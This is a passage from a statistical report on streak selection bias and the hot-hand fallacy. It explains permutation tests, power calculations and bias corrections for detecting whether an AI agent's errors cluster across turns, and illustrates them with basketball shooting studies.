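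The approximation already underestimates the size of the bias at *k* = 4, and it fails when streaks are rare. For an agent with a 20% error rate, 100 turns and *k* = 3, it gives a bias of −26 points, which is larger than the error rate itself. Such an episode has, on average, less than one turn that follows three errors. When streaks are this rare, the evaluator should simulate the chance model instead.

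*Supplement to "Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?"* (Miller and Sanjurjo, 2018) separates two reasons why the bias is larger for longer streaks. First, a longer streak uses up more of the successes. If 50 of 100 flips are heads and a streak has used three of them, 47 of the other 97 are heads, or 48.5%. That accounts for 1.5 points, but in Ritzwoller and Romano's simulations the rate after three heads was about four points below the overall rate. The rest comes from the second reason, which is that streaks overlap. A run of five heads contains three overlapping streaks of three, so the opportunities to see a streak continue are concentrated in a few sequences, and averaging by sequence gives each of those opportunities less weight.

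Even 100 turns may not be enough to make the bias negligible. According to Miller and Sanjurjo, when a fair coin is flipped 100 times, the expected rate of heads after five heads in a row is only 35%. If the success rate is 25%, the expected rate after three successes is 16%. The bias is larger in shorter sequences. With 40 turns, a success rate of 50% and *k* = 3, the expected streak gap is −20 points.

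### How real streakiness can look like none

Many conversations with a language model are far shorter than 40 turns. With 10 turns and *k* = 1, the bias in the streak gap is −1/9, or about −11 points. Carry-over effects could well be about as large, in which case the bias would hide them.

Suppose a model answers correctly half the time overall, but 56.5% of the time after a correct answer and 43.5% after a wrong one, a true gap of 13 points. If an evaluator calculates the gap in each of many ten-turn conversations and averages the results, the average will be almost exactly zero. For a second model with a true gap of 20 points, the average will be less than 6 points. An evaluator who expects independent turns to give a gap of zero would conclude that the first model has no dependence and the second has very little.

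Adding back 11 points only partly corrects the estimate, because the bias is larger when the dependence is real. In these two examples it is about 13 and 14 points. Miller and Sanjurjo found the same tendency in simulations of 100 shots with *k* = 3. The bias was especially large when a hidden "hot" state temporarily raised the player's success rate, since three hits in a row are an imperfect sign of that state. A correction based on the chance model will therefore usually leave the estimate too low.

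### The same bias in short time series

Statisticians have known about a closely related bias since the 1920s. *Autocorrelation* measures how strongly each value in a series is related to the one before it. To calculate it, an analyst subtracts the series' average from every value, which forces the differences to add up to zero. If one value is above the average, the others must on average be slightly below it. This creates a negative relationship between any two values, even in a random series. In their supplement, Miller and Sanjurjo show that the expected autocorrelation of such a series is −1/(*n* − 1), which equals the expected streak gap for *k* = 1.

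Economists encounter this bias when they follow many people or firms over a few periods and allow each one its own average. They call it Nickell bias, after a 1981 paper by Stephen Nickell. Ritzwoller, Romano and Shaikh (2024), in *Randomization Inference*, relate the negative bias in the streak gap to it. An evaluator with hundreds of short episodes has the same kind of data. *Back to Feedback* (2025) shows that the bias in such data is roughly inversely proportional to the number of periods, so doubling the length of each series cuts it by about half. Adding more series of the same length makes the estimate more precise but does not reduce the bias.

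More sophisticated methods reduce the bias but do not remove it. *Evaluation of statistical methods used in the analysis of interrupted time series* compared several methods on simulated data and found that all of them underestimated autocorrelation in short series, most of all when the true autocorrelation was large. Restricted maximum likelihood, which is designed to account for the fact that averages and trends are also estimated from the data, came closest to the true value. *Model-based bias correction for short AR(1) and AR(2) processes* (2020) provides corrections, fitted to millions of simulated series, for series in which each value depends on the previous one or two. An evaluator should test any such correction on simulated zeros and ones before applying it to outcome sequences.

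### When the bias shrinks or disappears

The simplest way to reduce the bias is to use longer episodes. For *k* = 1, the bias in the gap falls from 11 points with 10 turns to 5 points with 20 and 1 point with 100. Longer streaks need much longer episodes. If the outcome is rare, the bias may grow at first as episodes get longer. For example, when the true error rate is 15%, the measured error rate after an error is further below the truth with six turns than with three.

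Another remedy is to fix the number of post-streak turns in advance instead of the length of the episode. Miller and Sanjurjo point out that if a researcher keeps going until exactly *m* turns have followed a streak, the success rate on those turns is unbiased. A failure then delays the next streak but doesn't reduce the number of turns in the calculation. The wait can be very long, though. If an agent errs independently on 20% of its turns, an evaluator who wants ten turns that each follow three errors in a row will need about 1,250 turns on average. A conversation that long may also change the model's behaviour for other reasons, such as the amount of text in its context.

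Giving up early and discarding the incomplete episodes creates a bias in the opposite direction. Suppose someone wants two flips that follow a head but stops after three flips. Only the sequences HHT and HHH contain two such flips, and three of those four flips are heads, so the expected rate rises to 75%.

Using only the first post-streak turn in each episode avoids this problem. The outcome of that turn cannot affect whether it is selected, so the rate across episodes is unbiased even if every episode has the same fixed length. In the three-flip table, the first flip after a head is a head in three of the six sequences. However, this method discards all the later post-streak turns.

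Miller and Sanjurjo describe a less wasteful method for *k* = 1 that prevents the selected turns from overlapping. The evaluator reads the sequence from left to right, records the turn after a success, and then resumes looking for a success at the turn after the recorded one. In HHH, this means recording only the second flip, because a recorded success cannot be used to select the next turn. Whether a recorded turn is a success or a failure no longer affects which later turns are recorded, so the bias disappears. The same rule works for longer streaks if the evaluator restarts the streak count from zero after each recorded turn.

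Both methods give unbiased rates after successes and after failures, but the evaluator has to average each rate over all the episodes where that rate is defined before subtracting. Keeping only the episodes that have both rates brings the bias back. In the three-flip example, the expected gap would again be −1/2.

Pooling keeps all the data. The evaluator counts the post-streak turns and the successes among them across all episodes, then divides total successes by total turns, instead of calculating a rate for each episode. This gives every post-streak turn equal weight. In the three-flip table, the result is four heads out of eight, the correct 50%. With a limited number of episodes a small bias remains, but it vanishes as the number of episodes grows, even if each episode is short.

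Pooling is safe only if all the episodes have the same underlying rate. In the earlier example, with error rates of 5% on easy tasks and 35% on hard ones, the pooled error rate would be 31% after an error and 17% after a good turn, because most turns that follow an error come from the hard tasks. Averaging the first post-streak turns or the non-overlapping ones across such episodes has the same problem. Miller and Sanjurjo note that a regression can account for differences between players by giving each player a separate average, but that this strengthens the streak selection bias again. Shuffling the outcomes within each episode deals with both problems, because each shuffled sequence keeps the episode's own error rate and has the same selection bias as the original would have under the chance model.

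## Testing dependence by shuffling the order

An evaluator can avoid calculating the streak selection bias by comparing each episode with shuffled copies of itself. Under the chance model, an episode with six errors was equally likely to have them in any other positions. If the real episode is much streakier than most of its shuffled copies, the chance model is hard to believe. This comparison, called a *permutation test*, needs only the recorded scores, so the evaluator doesn't have to run the model again.

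### The procedure

1. Choose a statistic that measures streakiness, such as the streak gap, before looking at the results.
2. Calculate it for the observed outcome sequence.
3. Shuffle the outcomes within the episode and calculate the statistic again. Repeat this thousands of times or, if the episode is short, go through every possible order.
4. Find the share of these orders, including the observed one, in which the statistic is at least as extreme as in the observed sequence. This share is the *p-value*. A small p-value, conventionally below 0.05, is evidence against the chance model.

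Suppose an agent fails four times and then succeeds four times. One simple statistic is the number of runs, which are unbroken stretches of the same outcome, including stretches of one. Fewer runs mean longer streaks, and this sequence has only two. Four failures and four successes can come in 70 orders, and only two of them, all failures first or all successes first, have as few as two runs. The p-value is therefore 2/70, or about 0.03.

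The transcript at the start of this report had six errors in 20 tool calls, which could have been arranged in 38,760 orders. The error rate was 51 percentage points higher after an error than after a good call. The gap is at least that large in 540 of the possible orders, so the p-value is 0.014. The p-value would be misleading if the evaluator had picked the transcript because of its five consecutive errors.

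With longer sequences, a random sample of orders is enough. *The Hot Hand in the Wild* (Pelechrinis and Winston, 2020) gives an example of 22 basketball shots, ten of which went in. The player made 55% of the shots that followed a hit. Across 500 random shuffles of the sequence, that percentage averaged 42%, and it exceeded 55% in only 5% of the shuffles.

### Why the test is exact

If an agent errs with probability *p* on every turn, independently, then any particular order of six errors and 14 good calls has probability *p*^6 × (1 − *p*)^14. Once the number of errors is known, all 38,760 orders are therefore equally likely whatever *p* is, so the evaluator doesn't have to estimate it. The observed order has a 5% chance of being among the most extreme 5%. This holds for any statistic and for short episodes as well as long ones.

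The shuffled sequences have the same length and number of errors as the original, so they share its streak selection bias. In the basketball example, shuffling automatically gave the right benchmark for the rate after a hit, which was 42% rather than the player's overall rate of 45%.

Ritzwoller and Romano proved that any test of the chance model with a false alarm rate of exactly 5% at every possible error rate must be a permutation test, meaning that for any given number of errors, it rejects exactly 5% of the possible orders. To see why, suppose a test rejected more than 5% of the orders with six errors. It would have to reject fewer than 5% of the orders with some other number of errors to compensate. But the underlying error rate determines how often each number of errors occurs, so the excess and the shortfall might cancel at one error rate but could not cancel at all of them. A test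 that relies on a normal curve is therefore only approximately right, even after a correction for the bias.

A permutation test is often slightly too strict, because a short episode allows only a few different p-values. In the example with eight turns, the next smallest p-value after 2/70 is 8/70, or 0.11. A 5% test therefore rejects only for the two most extreme orders, and its actual false alarm rate is 2.9%. Miller and Sanjurjo note that some episodes can never produce a rejection. For example, ten turns with a single error have only ten possible orders, so no p-value can be below 0.10.

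The argument also requires that every order could have occurred. If a program stops each episode at the first success, it would never have recorded most of the shuffled orders, and the test would find streaks that the stopping rule created. If turns are missing for reasons unrelated to the outcomes, the evaluator can still run the test by leaving the blanks in place and shuffling the scores among the remaining turns.

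### Correcting the estimate

The shuffles also provide a corrected estimate of the streak gap:

corrected gap = observed gap − average gap in the shuffled sequences

In the eight-turn example, a failure followed three of the four failures and none of the three successes that had a turn after them, so the observed gap is 75 percentage points. The average gap over the shuffled orders is −1/7, or about −14 points, so the corrected gap is about 89 points.

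This estimate is exactly unbiased if the chance model holds. Miller and Sanjurjo's correction, which simulates independent outcomes at the player's observed success rate, is only approximately unbiased. Either correction will usually leave the estimate somewhat too low if the dependence is real, as explained in the previous section.

An estimate from a single episode also has a wide margin of error. For *k* = 1 and 100 turns, an approximate 95% confidence interval extends about 20 points on either side. That interval is suitable when the dependence is weak. For larger samples with stronger dependence, Ritzwoller and Romano recommend methods such as the moving blocks bootstrap, which resamples stretches of consecutive turns and so preserves the dependence between them.

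### Combining many episodes

Most conversations are too short to test alone, so the evaluator needs to combine them. In a *stratified* permutation test, the evaluator calculates the gap in each conversation and averages the gaps. They then shuffle the order within each conversation separately, recalculate the average gap, and repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of shuffled averages at least as large as the observed one.

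The shuffle must keep each score in its own episode, because moving scores between episodes would spread the errors from hard tasks over easy ones and make the real data look streaky by comparison.

Some episodes have no gap to average, for instance because they contain no errors. The evaluator leaves these out and applies the same rule to the shuffled data, where an episode may have a gap in one shuffle and not in the next. Gaps are often missing when the test looks at long streaks. In three quarters of the possible orders of the 20 tool calls, no call follows three consecutive errors, so *D*₃ does not exist.

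Episodes also differ in how much their gaps vary by chance. Miller and Sanjurjo therefore standardise each player's gap before averaging, by subtracting the mean expected under the chance model and dividing by the standard deviation. This stops a few very noisy episodes from dominating the result.

An average works well for finding a weak tendency that many episodes share, but it can miss a strong tendency in a single one. Ritzwoller and Romano (2021), in *Online Appendix for Uncertainty in the Hot Hand Fallacy*, describe alternatives that use a separate p-value for each sequence. One takes the smallest p-value as its statistic. Another, Fisher's method, adds up the logarithms of the p-values, so that several moderately small ones count together. In both cases the evaluator shuffles the episodes to see how extreme the combined statistic is.

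These methods can give very different results. On the 1985 basketball data with *k* = 1, the average gap gave a p-value of 0.15, Fisher's method 0.04 and the smallest-p-value method 0.003, largely because one player, Shooter 109, was far streakier than the others. An evaluator should therefore choose the method in advance, based on whether they are concerned about a general tendency or a few bad episodes.

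### Choosing a statistic

The three most common statistics are the streak gap for *k* = 1, the number of runs and the lag-one correlation (the autocorrelation described in the previous section). They measure almost the same thing. The number of runs is one more than the number of times the outcome changes between neighbouring turns. If the total number of errors is fixed and more of them directly follow another error, the outcome changes less often, the gap is larger and the correlation is higher. The statistics differ only in how they treat the first and last turns. For the 20 tool calls, the p-value is 0.014 for both the gap and the lag-one correlation, and 0.017 for the number of runs.

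The test based on the number of runs is called the Wald–Wolfowitz test. Ritzwoller and Romano show that in long sequences it becomes equivalent to the permutation test with *D*₁. They also show that when each outcome depends only on the one before it, no other unbiased test is more likely to detect the dependence in large samples.

Pelechrinis and Winston report a p-value of 0.1 from the Wald–Wolfowitz test on their 22 shots, twice the 0.05 from their permutation test. They attribute the difference to streak selection bias, but the Wald–Wolfowitz test doesn't have this bias, because its expected number of runs already accounts for how many shots went in. The difference more likely arises because the test is usually two-sided, so it also counts sequences with unusually many runs, which roughly doubles the p-value.

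If a model becomes more careful after a mistake, its errors will be more evenly spread than they would be by chance. An evaluator who suspects this should use a two-sided test, and a simple way is to double the smaller of the two one-sided p-values. If the only concern is that errors cluster, a one-sided test is more likely to detect clustering.

Statistics that compare each turn only with the one before can miss other kinds of streak. Miller and Sanjurjo (2014), in *A Cold Shower for the Hot Hand Fallacy*, point out that a player might have long streaks of hits but alternate between hits and misses the rest of the time, and the two patterns would partly cancel out in the number of runs. A temporary "hot" state is also hard to detect with these statistics, because a single hit is weak evidence that the player is in it.

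Miller and Sanjurjo used three statistics instead: how often a player was on a streak of at least three hits, the success rate after such a streak, and the length of the longest streak. Because the three tend to rise and fall together, a standard correction for running three tests would have been too strict. They combined the statistics into one weighted score and tested it by shuffling.

An evaluator who chose the longest streak as the test statistic because five consecutive errors stood out in the 20 tool calls would overstate the evidence. Only 225 of the 38,760 orders contain a streak of five or more errors, which gives a p-value of 0.006, less than half the p-value from the streak gap. If several statistics are reasonable, the evaluator can calculate all of them for every shuffle and use the smallest p-value as the test statistic. The shuffled data then show how small the smallest p-value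 tends to be by chance.

### Finding out which models are streaky

A stratified test can show that at least one episode departs from the chance model, but not which one. Testing each episode or model separately increases the chance of at least one false positive. If ten models all have independent turns and the evaluator tests each at the 5% level, there is a 40% chance that at least one will appear streaky.

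Ritzwoller and Romano use a step-down procedure to keep the chance of any false alarm at 5%. The evaluator sorts the *s* p-values from smallest to largest and compares the *i*th smallest with

1 − 0.95^(1 / (*s* − *i* + 1))

The procedure starts with the smallest p-value and stops at the first one that exceeds its threshold. Every model before that point counts as streaky. With ten models, the first three thresholds are 0.0051, 0.0057 and 0.0064. If the three smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.0055 and 0.02, two models count as streaky. The second would not have counted at a fixed threshold of 0.0051, so raising the threshold after each rejection gives the procedure some extra power.

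These thresholds assume that the tests are independent. If several models ran at the same time on one server, a fault could spoil the same turn for all of them. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides 0.05 by the number of tests and works whether or not they are independent. Ritzwoller and Romano applied it to the daily stock price movements of 30 large American companies, which are exposed to common economic shocks. Six had p-values below 0.05 for *D*₁, but none was below the corrected threshold of 0.0017.

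These corrections make it almost impossible to single out individual episodes from a large collection. With 1,000 episodes, the first step-down threshold is about 0.00005. For an episode of 20 turns with six errors, at most one of the 38,760 possible orders could give a p-value below that. It makes more sense to combine all the episodes for each model or type of task and then compare a small number of p-values.

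The number of positive results can be informative even when none passes the correction. Miller and Sanjurjo, and Pelechrinis and Winston, compare this number with the number expected by chance. If an evaluator tests 100 models at the 5% level, about five should appear streaky by chance, and the probability of 12 or more is about 0.4%. Twelve positive results would be good evidence that some of the models are streaky, but would not show which ones. This calculation also assumes that the tests are independent.

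### How many turns are needed

A test that finds nothing is informative only if it had a good chance of detecting an effect that matters. This chance is called the test's *power*, and it depends on how much the streak gap varies by luck. Ritzwoller and Romano derived the large-sample variance of √*n* × *D*ₖ under the chance model:

[*p*(1 − *p*)]^(1 − *k*) × [(1 − *p*)^*k* + *p*^*k*]

For *k* = 1 this equals 1 at every error rate, so the standard error of the gap is 1/√*n*, or 10 points with 100 turns. For a one-sided 5% test to have 80% power, the true gap must be about 2.49 standard errors. The required number of turns is therefore 2.49² times the variance, divided by the square of the gap. For a gap of 10 points, this gives:

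| Error rate | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 | *k* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 620 | 1,200 | 2,500 |
| 20% | 620 | 2,600 | 12,600 |
| 10% | 620 | 5,600 | 55,700 |
| 5% | 620 | 11,800 | 235,000 |

*Approximate number of turns needed to detect a 10-point streak gap with 80% power.*

With 100 turns and *k* = 1, the test would detect a 10-point gap about a quarter of the time. Halving the gap quadruples the number of turns needed. With enough data, the test can detect very small gaps. Ritzwoller and Romano found clear evidence of a corrected gap of 2.6 points in a year of minute-by-minute movements of the Dow Jones index, which gave them almost 102,000 observations.

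The numbers for *k* = 3 grow so quickly because few turns follow a long streak of errors. In 300 turns with a 50% error rate, about 37 turns follow three consecutive errors. With a 10% error rate, the expected number is 0.3, so most samples would contain none. The evaluator would have plenty of data on what happens after three good turns but almost none on what happens after three errors. Statistics based on long streaks are therefore usually of little use for studying rare misbehaviour.

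Even for *k* = 1, rare errors are harder to study than the table suggests. At a 1% overall error rate, a 10-point gap means an error rate of 0.9% after a good turn and 10.9% after an error. A sample of 620 turns would contain about six errors, and about half of such samples would have no two errors in a row. The test could not find clustering in those samples, so its power would be far below 80%.

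If one error only doubles the chance of another, the same formula gives a requirement of about 220 turns at an error rate of 20%, 750 at 10%, 2,700 at 5% and 63,000 at 1%. The true requirements are somewhat higher, particularly for rare errors, because the gap varies more when the dependence is real.

Short conversations add to the difficulty. If a model errs on 10% of its turns, about three quarters of its ten-turn conversations will contain at most one error. Those conversations cannot show whether one error leads to another, so 62 ten-turn conversations are much less informative than a single episode of 620 turns. An evaluator planning a study of short episodes should simulate the whole test with realistic lengths and error rates instead of relying on the formula.

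The choice of *k* matters too, because the dependence may begin only after several identical outcomes. Ritzwoller and Romano calculated the power for different combinations at a success rate of 50%. Their results imply the following requirements:

| Statistic | Gap appears after 1 outcome | After 2 in a row | After 3 in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| *D*₁ | 620 | 2,500 | 9,900 |
| *D*₂ | 1,200 | 1,200 | 4,900 |
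| *D*₃ | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 |

*Approximate number of turns needed to detect a 10-point gap with 80% power, at an error rate of 50%.*

The best statistic has a streak length that matches the point where the dependence begins. The requirement quadruples if the evaluator uses *D*₁ when the model's behaviour changes only after three errors in a row, or *D*₃ when a single error is enough. *D*₃ is a reasonable choice when errors are common and the evaluator has a specific reason to expect a delayed effect. If errors are rare, *D*₁ is usually the only practical option.

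The effect may also appear in only some models or episodes. If half of them are streaky, the average gap is half as large, and the evaluator needs four times as many turns to detect it. Ritzwoller and Romano used this reasoning to judge four basketball shooting experiments. They supposed that half of the players shoot 3.8 percentage points better than usual after a hit and 3.8 points worse after a miss, while the other half are unaffected. They based the 3.8-point figure on how much shooting percentages differ between professional players, and considered the scenario a generous estimate of the hot hand.

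Their formula implies that detecting this pattern would take about 4,300 shots. The 1985 experiment had about 2,500. Two later studies, with about 5,600 and 8,400, had reasonable power. But if the effect begins only after three hits or misses in a row, the requirement rises to about 17,000 shots, and none of the four experiments had adequate power. The requirement is also about 17,000 if a single hit or miss is enough but only a quarter of the players are streaky.

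Researchers who run shooting experiments increase statistical power by having each player shoot from a distance where they make about half their shots. An evaluator could similarly choose tasks that a model gets wrong about half the time. This would produce many more errors to study, but mistakes on hard tasks might affect the model's later answers differently than rare mistakes on easy tasks do.

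### What a rejection means

If the evaluator chose the test in advance and it gives a small p-value, the order of the outcomes probably matters. Shuffling within episodes rules out the explanation that some episodes had higher error rates than others. Carry-over could still explain the result, but so could server faults, changes in difficulty or repeated grading mistakes.

Failing to reject the chance model is weaker evidence than rejecting it. Miller and Sanjurjo quote the economist Hendrik Houthakker's remark that each test can detect only certain patterns, so researchers can disprove complete randomness but never prove it. An evaluator can conclude at most that a gap large enough for the test to detect reliably is unlikely.

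The scores of the agent that failed four times and then succeeded four times had a p-value of 0.03. Each failure may have made the next more likely until something broke the pattern, or the agent may have worked out how to do the task on its fifth attempt, unaffected by its failures. Both explanations predict the same eight scores, so shuffling the scores cannot show which explanation is correct.

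## What the corrected tests found in basketball

Gilovich, Vallone and Tversky found no sign of streaks in the shots from their 1985 hot-hand study. In later analyses of the same shots, Miller and Sanjurjo found large streaks after correcting the bias, while Ritzwoller and Romano found consistent evidence of streaks for only one player.

Researchers disagree partly about which question they are trying to answer. Ritzwoller and Romano point out that people often confuse three questions: whether shots depend on earlier shots at all, how large and common the dependence is, and whether people overestimate it. Each needs different evidence, and evaluators of AI models can confuse them just as easily.

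### The 1985 experiment

Gilovich, Vallone and Tversky studied professional games, but defenders may guard a successful shooter more closely, which could hide a hot hand. So they also ran a controlled experiment with 26 players from Cornell University's men's and women's teams. Most players took 100 shots, but three of the men took 90, 75 and 50. The researchers chose a distance for each player from which they would make about half their shots, and players had to change position after every shot.

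On average, players made 49% of their shots after three or more hits in a row and 45% after three or more misses. One player, who made only a quarter of her shots, never took a shot after three hits, so the streak gap could be calculated for only 25 players. Their average gap was 3 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.49. The researchers concluded that the players' shooting resembled coin tossing.

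Even if the method had been unbiased, the data would not have supported this conclusion. The p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly −7 to 13 points, so the experiment could not rule out a gap of 10 points. Some of the individual gaps were also very noisy. One man took only three shots after three hits and missed them all, so his gap was −43 points, and it counted as much in the average as anyone else's. An evaluator who finds no significant dependence should report the interval as well as the p-value, because the interval shows how large an effect could still be present.

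### The corrected gap

For a player who takes 100 shots and makes half of them, the streak selection bias on this measure is −8 percentage points. Miller and Sanjurjo subtracted each player's bias, which raised the average gap from 3 to 13 points. The standard error is 4.7 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4 to 22 points. Permutation tests gave a similar level of significance.

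After the correction, 19 of the 25 players had a positive gap. Five players' gaps were individually significant at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce one or two. The probability of five or more by chance is about 0.7%.

Miller and Sanjurjo showed how large 13 percentage points is by comparing it with a gap between players in the National Basketball Association (NBA), the main American professional league. In the 2015–16 season, the best three-point shooter was 12 percentage points more accurate than the median one.

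### Shooter 109

Ritzwoller and Romano then asked which players were responsible. After they corrected for testing 26 players, only one, Shooter 109 in the dataset, consistently departed from the chance model. He missed his first nine shots. Soon afterwards he made 16 of 17, missed 15 of 18, and then made 16 in a row. His p-value for *k* = 1 was 0.0001, far below the corrected threshold of about 0.002.

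The 1985 researchers noticed this player but remarked that "we might expect one significant result out of 26 by chance". That would be a fair response to a p-value of 0.04, but this player's was 0.0001. The probability that the smallest of 26 p-values would be that low by chance is about 0.3%.

The results for the whole group depend on the length of streak:

| Streak length *k* | Average corrected gap | p-value for the average | Players significant after correction for multiple tests |
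|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 2 points | 0.146 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 points | 0.040 | 2 |
| 3 | 13 points | 0.004 | 1 |
| 4 | 10 points | 0.072 | 0 |

*The 1985 experiment. The gaps for k = 2 to 4 come from Miller and Sanjurjo, and the p-values and player counts from Ritzwoller and Romano. The gap for k = 1 is the value that the p-value implies.*

Ritzwoller and Romano repeated the group tests without Shooter 109. They used four streak lengths and two statistics: the streak gap, and the difference between a player's hit rate after a streak of hits and the player's overall hit rate. Only one of the eight tests remained significant at the 5% level. They concluded that the evidence against chance in this experiment was limited to Shooter 109.

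That is a reasonable summary for *k* = 1, where Shooter 109's corrected gap of 38 points accounts for about 1.5 points of the average gap of about 2. But the test that remained significant was the streak gap for *k* = 3, which Miller and Sanjurjo had emphasised. Although Shooter 109's gap on that measure was 56 points, leaving him out lowers the average only from 13 points to 11. Of the other 24 players, 18 have a positive gap.

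Miller and Sanjurjo had chosen *k* = 3 before this analysis appeared, partly because people usually perceive a streak only at the third identical outcome. The pattern in the table is also close to what a delayed effect would produce. If a player's accuracy changed only after three identical outcomes and the gap was then 13 points, Ritzwoller and Romano's formulas give an expected gap of about 3 points for *k* = 1 and 6.5 for *k* = 2. The estimates are too imprecise to show that there was a delayed effect, but a small gap at *k* = 1 doesn't rule one out.

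Removing the streakiest player also makes the remaining players look less streaky than they are. If all 26 players had shot independently, dropping the one with the largest gap would still have lowered the group's result by roughly 0.4 standard errors. An evaluator can correct for this by removing the streakiest unit from every shuffled dataset too.

The 1985 data are therefore not enough to tell whether one player was extremely streaky and the rest were not, or many were mildly streaky. An evaluator would need to respond differently to these two cases. Suppose an agent has an average streak gap of 2 points across 25 types of task because one type has a gap of 50 points and the others have none. The developer should look for a fault in that one type of task, such as a tool that stays broken after its first failure, instead of retraining the agent to recover better from mistakes.

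The developer can also check the result on new episodes of that task, an advantage over anyone who has only Shooter 109's original 100 shots.

### Other shooting experiments

Miller and Sanjurjo also corrected the results of other experiments. In 2013, Avugos and colleagues closely replicated the 1985 study with Olympic players, who took only 40 shots each. The average gap was −2 points, which looked like further evidence against the hot hand. But with so few shots, independent shooting would give a gap of −20 points, so the corrected figure is about +18. In another part of the experiment, players rated their confidence before each shot, and the correction changed the gap from −9 to +11 points. Avugos and colleagues declined to share their raw data, so Miller and Sanjurjo worked from published averages and could not correct each player's result separately.

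The NBA's annual three-point contest provides a larger set of shots by elite players with no defenders. Koehler and Conley examined four years of contests in 2003 and found no hot hand. Miller and Sanjurjo collected 28 years of data and studied the 33 players who had taken at least 100 shots. The average corrected gap was 8 percentage points, and the gap was individually significant at the 5% level for eight of the players.

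Two smaller groups of players took many more shots each. The table shows all five corrected gaps for streaks of three:

| Experiment | Shots per player | Average corrected gap |
|---|---|---|
| Avugos and colleagues | 40 | 18 points |
| 1985 experiment | 100 for most players | 13 points |
| NBA three-point contest | 100 or more | 8 points |
| Jagacinski and colleagues (1979) | 540 | 7 points |
| Miller and Sanjurjo's own experiment | 900 or more | 4 points |

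All the gaps are positive, but they are smaller in the experiments with more shots per player. The players and conditions also differed, so the number of shots may not be the reason. Still, the estimates from short sequences deserve less weight because they rely more on the bias correction, which accounts for all of the 18 points in the experiment by Avugos and colleagues.

Miller and Sanjurjo describe the effects as moderate to large and consider the estimates conservative, because the correction is usually too small for streaky players. Ritzwoller and Romano reply with the power calculations described in the previous section. These cover four of the experiments in the table, all but the one by Avugos and colleagues, and all four were too small to detect a realistic effect that begins after three identical outcomes.

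Miller and Sanjurjo compare the effect with how much professional players differ in accuracy, and conclude that 13 points is large. Ritzwoller and Romano use the same comparison to argue that such a large effect is unlikely to be typical. They say a gap of 38 points after a single shot, like Shooter 109's, would mean a player switching between the accuracy of the best and the worst shooters in the NBA. If most players' effects are much smaller, these experiments cannot measure them well. Ritzwoller and Romano accept that the data therefore also cannot show that the typical effect is small.

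The two sides disagree much less about whether any dependence exists. Ritzwoller and Romano consider Shooter 109 strong evidence that some players are streaky some of the time. They also cite p-values of 0.008 for Miller and Sanjurjo's own experiment and below 0.001 for the three-point contest, although the p-value for the 1979 experiment was 0.34. These tests compared each player's hit rate after three hits with their overall hit rate. Each of the three datasets contained one player who was far streakier than the others, so a significant group result doesn't show that most players are streaky.

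### Shot location

More recent work on the three-point contest suggests that the dependence may exist only under certain conditions. Contestants take five shots from each of five places around the basket, with 60 seconds for all 25. Lantis and Nesson (2021), in *The Hot Hand in the NBA 3-Point Contest*, compared consecutive shots from the same place with consecutive shots separated by a move to the next place. They analysed contests from 1986 to 2019, using data that Miller and Sanjurjo had collected.

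At the same location, making one shot raised the probability of making the next by between 4.9 and 9.5 percentage points, depending on which of the five shots it was. The effect disappeared when players moved to a new location. Players who had made their last shot at the old location were 2 percentage points less likely to make their first at the new one, but this difference was not statistically significant. Even three hits in a row made no difference after a move.

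The most recent shot also mattered most. Compared with players who had just missed three shots, those who had missed two and then made one were 5.6 percentage points more likely to make the next, and those who had missed one and then made two were nearly 8 percentage points more likely. Players who had made two and then missed one had no advantage over those who had missed three. These results do not fit an effect that begins only after three identical outcomes.

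Miller and Sanjurjo, in *Is it a Fallacy to Believe in the Hot Hand*, found signs of a hot hand even on the first shot from a new location. Lantis and Nesson trace part of the difference to how Miller and Sanjurjo treated the start of each round. Miller and Sanjurjo counted the first three shots of a round as not following a streak, because the player could not yet have made three in a row. Players also shoot worse at the start of a round, so this choice lowered the comparison group's success rate and made the effect of a streak look larger. Without those shots, the estimated effect on the first shot at a location fell from almost 9 points to about 5.

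An evaluator could easily make the same mistake with a language model. The first turn of a conversation follows neither an error nor a good turn, so it belongs in neither group. If the evaluator counts it among the turns that follow a good turn, and first turns are easier than later ones, the measured error rate after a good turn will be too low and the streak gap too large.

Lantis and Nesson suggest that repeating the same movement helps players adjust it, and that changing position disrupts this. However, players who shoot better from some places than others would also produce clusters of hits at those places, even if no shot affected the next. The 1985 experiment is also hard to reconcile with their explanation, because its players changed position after every shot and Shooter 109 was still extremely streaky. *Hot Shots* (Lantis and Nesson, 2021) found that in real games, where consecutive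 shots usually come from different places, making one ordinary shot did not make the next more likely to go in.

The contest data still show how an overall average can hide the conditions under which dependence appears. If an agent's errors cluster only when it uses the same tool several times in a row, an evaluator who averages over all turns will underestimate the clustering and miss a clue to its cause. By recording which tool the agent used on each turn, the evaluator could calculate separate gaps for turns where the tool stayed the same and turns where it changed.

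### Whether people overestimate streaks

People can overestimate the hot hand even when it is real. The 1985 researchers asked 100 basketball fans about an imaginary player who makes half of all shots. On average, the fans expected this player to make 61% of shots after a hit and 42% after a miss, a gap of 19 points. In the 1985 shooting experiment, the corrected gap after a single hit or miss was only about 2 points, with a 95% interval from roughly −2 to 6.

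That comparison suggests, but does not prove, that the fans greatly overestimated the effect. Ritzwoller and Romano point out that people's answers to questions about imaginary situations are often unreliable, and that the wording may have encouraged the fans to expect streaks. The fans may also have been thinking of real games. *Explaining to Gilovich about the hot hand* (2015), a post on a statistics blog, accepts that the 1985 study was wrong about whether the hot hand exists, but finds convincing its evidence that fans exaggerate the effect. It also accepts the study's finding that people see a hot hand in random sequences.

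Miller and Sanjurjo dispute the idea that believers in the hot hand are simply mistaken. In the 1985 experiment, players also bet small amounts of money on whether upcoming shots would go in. When Miller and Sanjurjo combined these bets, they found that players were about 7 percentage points more likely to make a shot when the bettor had predicted a hit. The original researchers had concluded that the players could not predict the results, but they had tested each bettor separately, which left them with little statistical power.

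In their own experiment, Miller and Sanjurjo asked semi-professional players to rank their teammates by how much each would improve after three hits. The players had not watched the experiment, but their rankings correlated with the results at 0.60 in the expected direction.

These results suggest that players know something about who is streaky and when a shot is likely to go in. They do not show whether players judge the size of the effect correctly. A player could rank teammates correctly from most to least streaky while believing that all of them are three times streakier than they are. Similarly, a bet on a hit shows that the bettor thinks a hit is more likely than a miss, but not how much more likely.

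Ritzwoller and Romano propose a more direct test, in which an observer would state the probability that each shot will go in before the player takes it. The observer would earn more for high probabilities when the player scores and for low ones when the player misses. Researchers could then compare the observer's stated probabilities after hits and after misses with the player's actual results.

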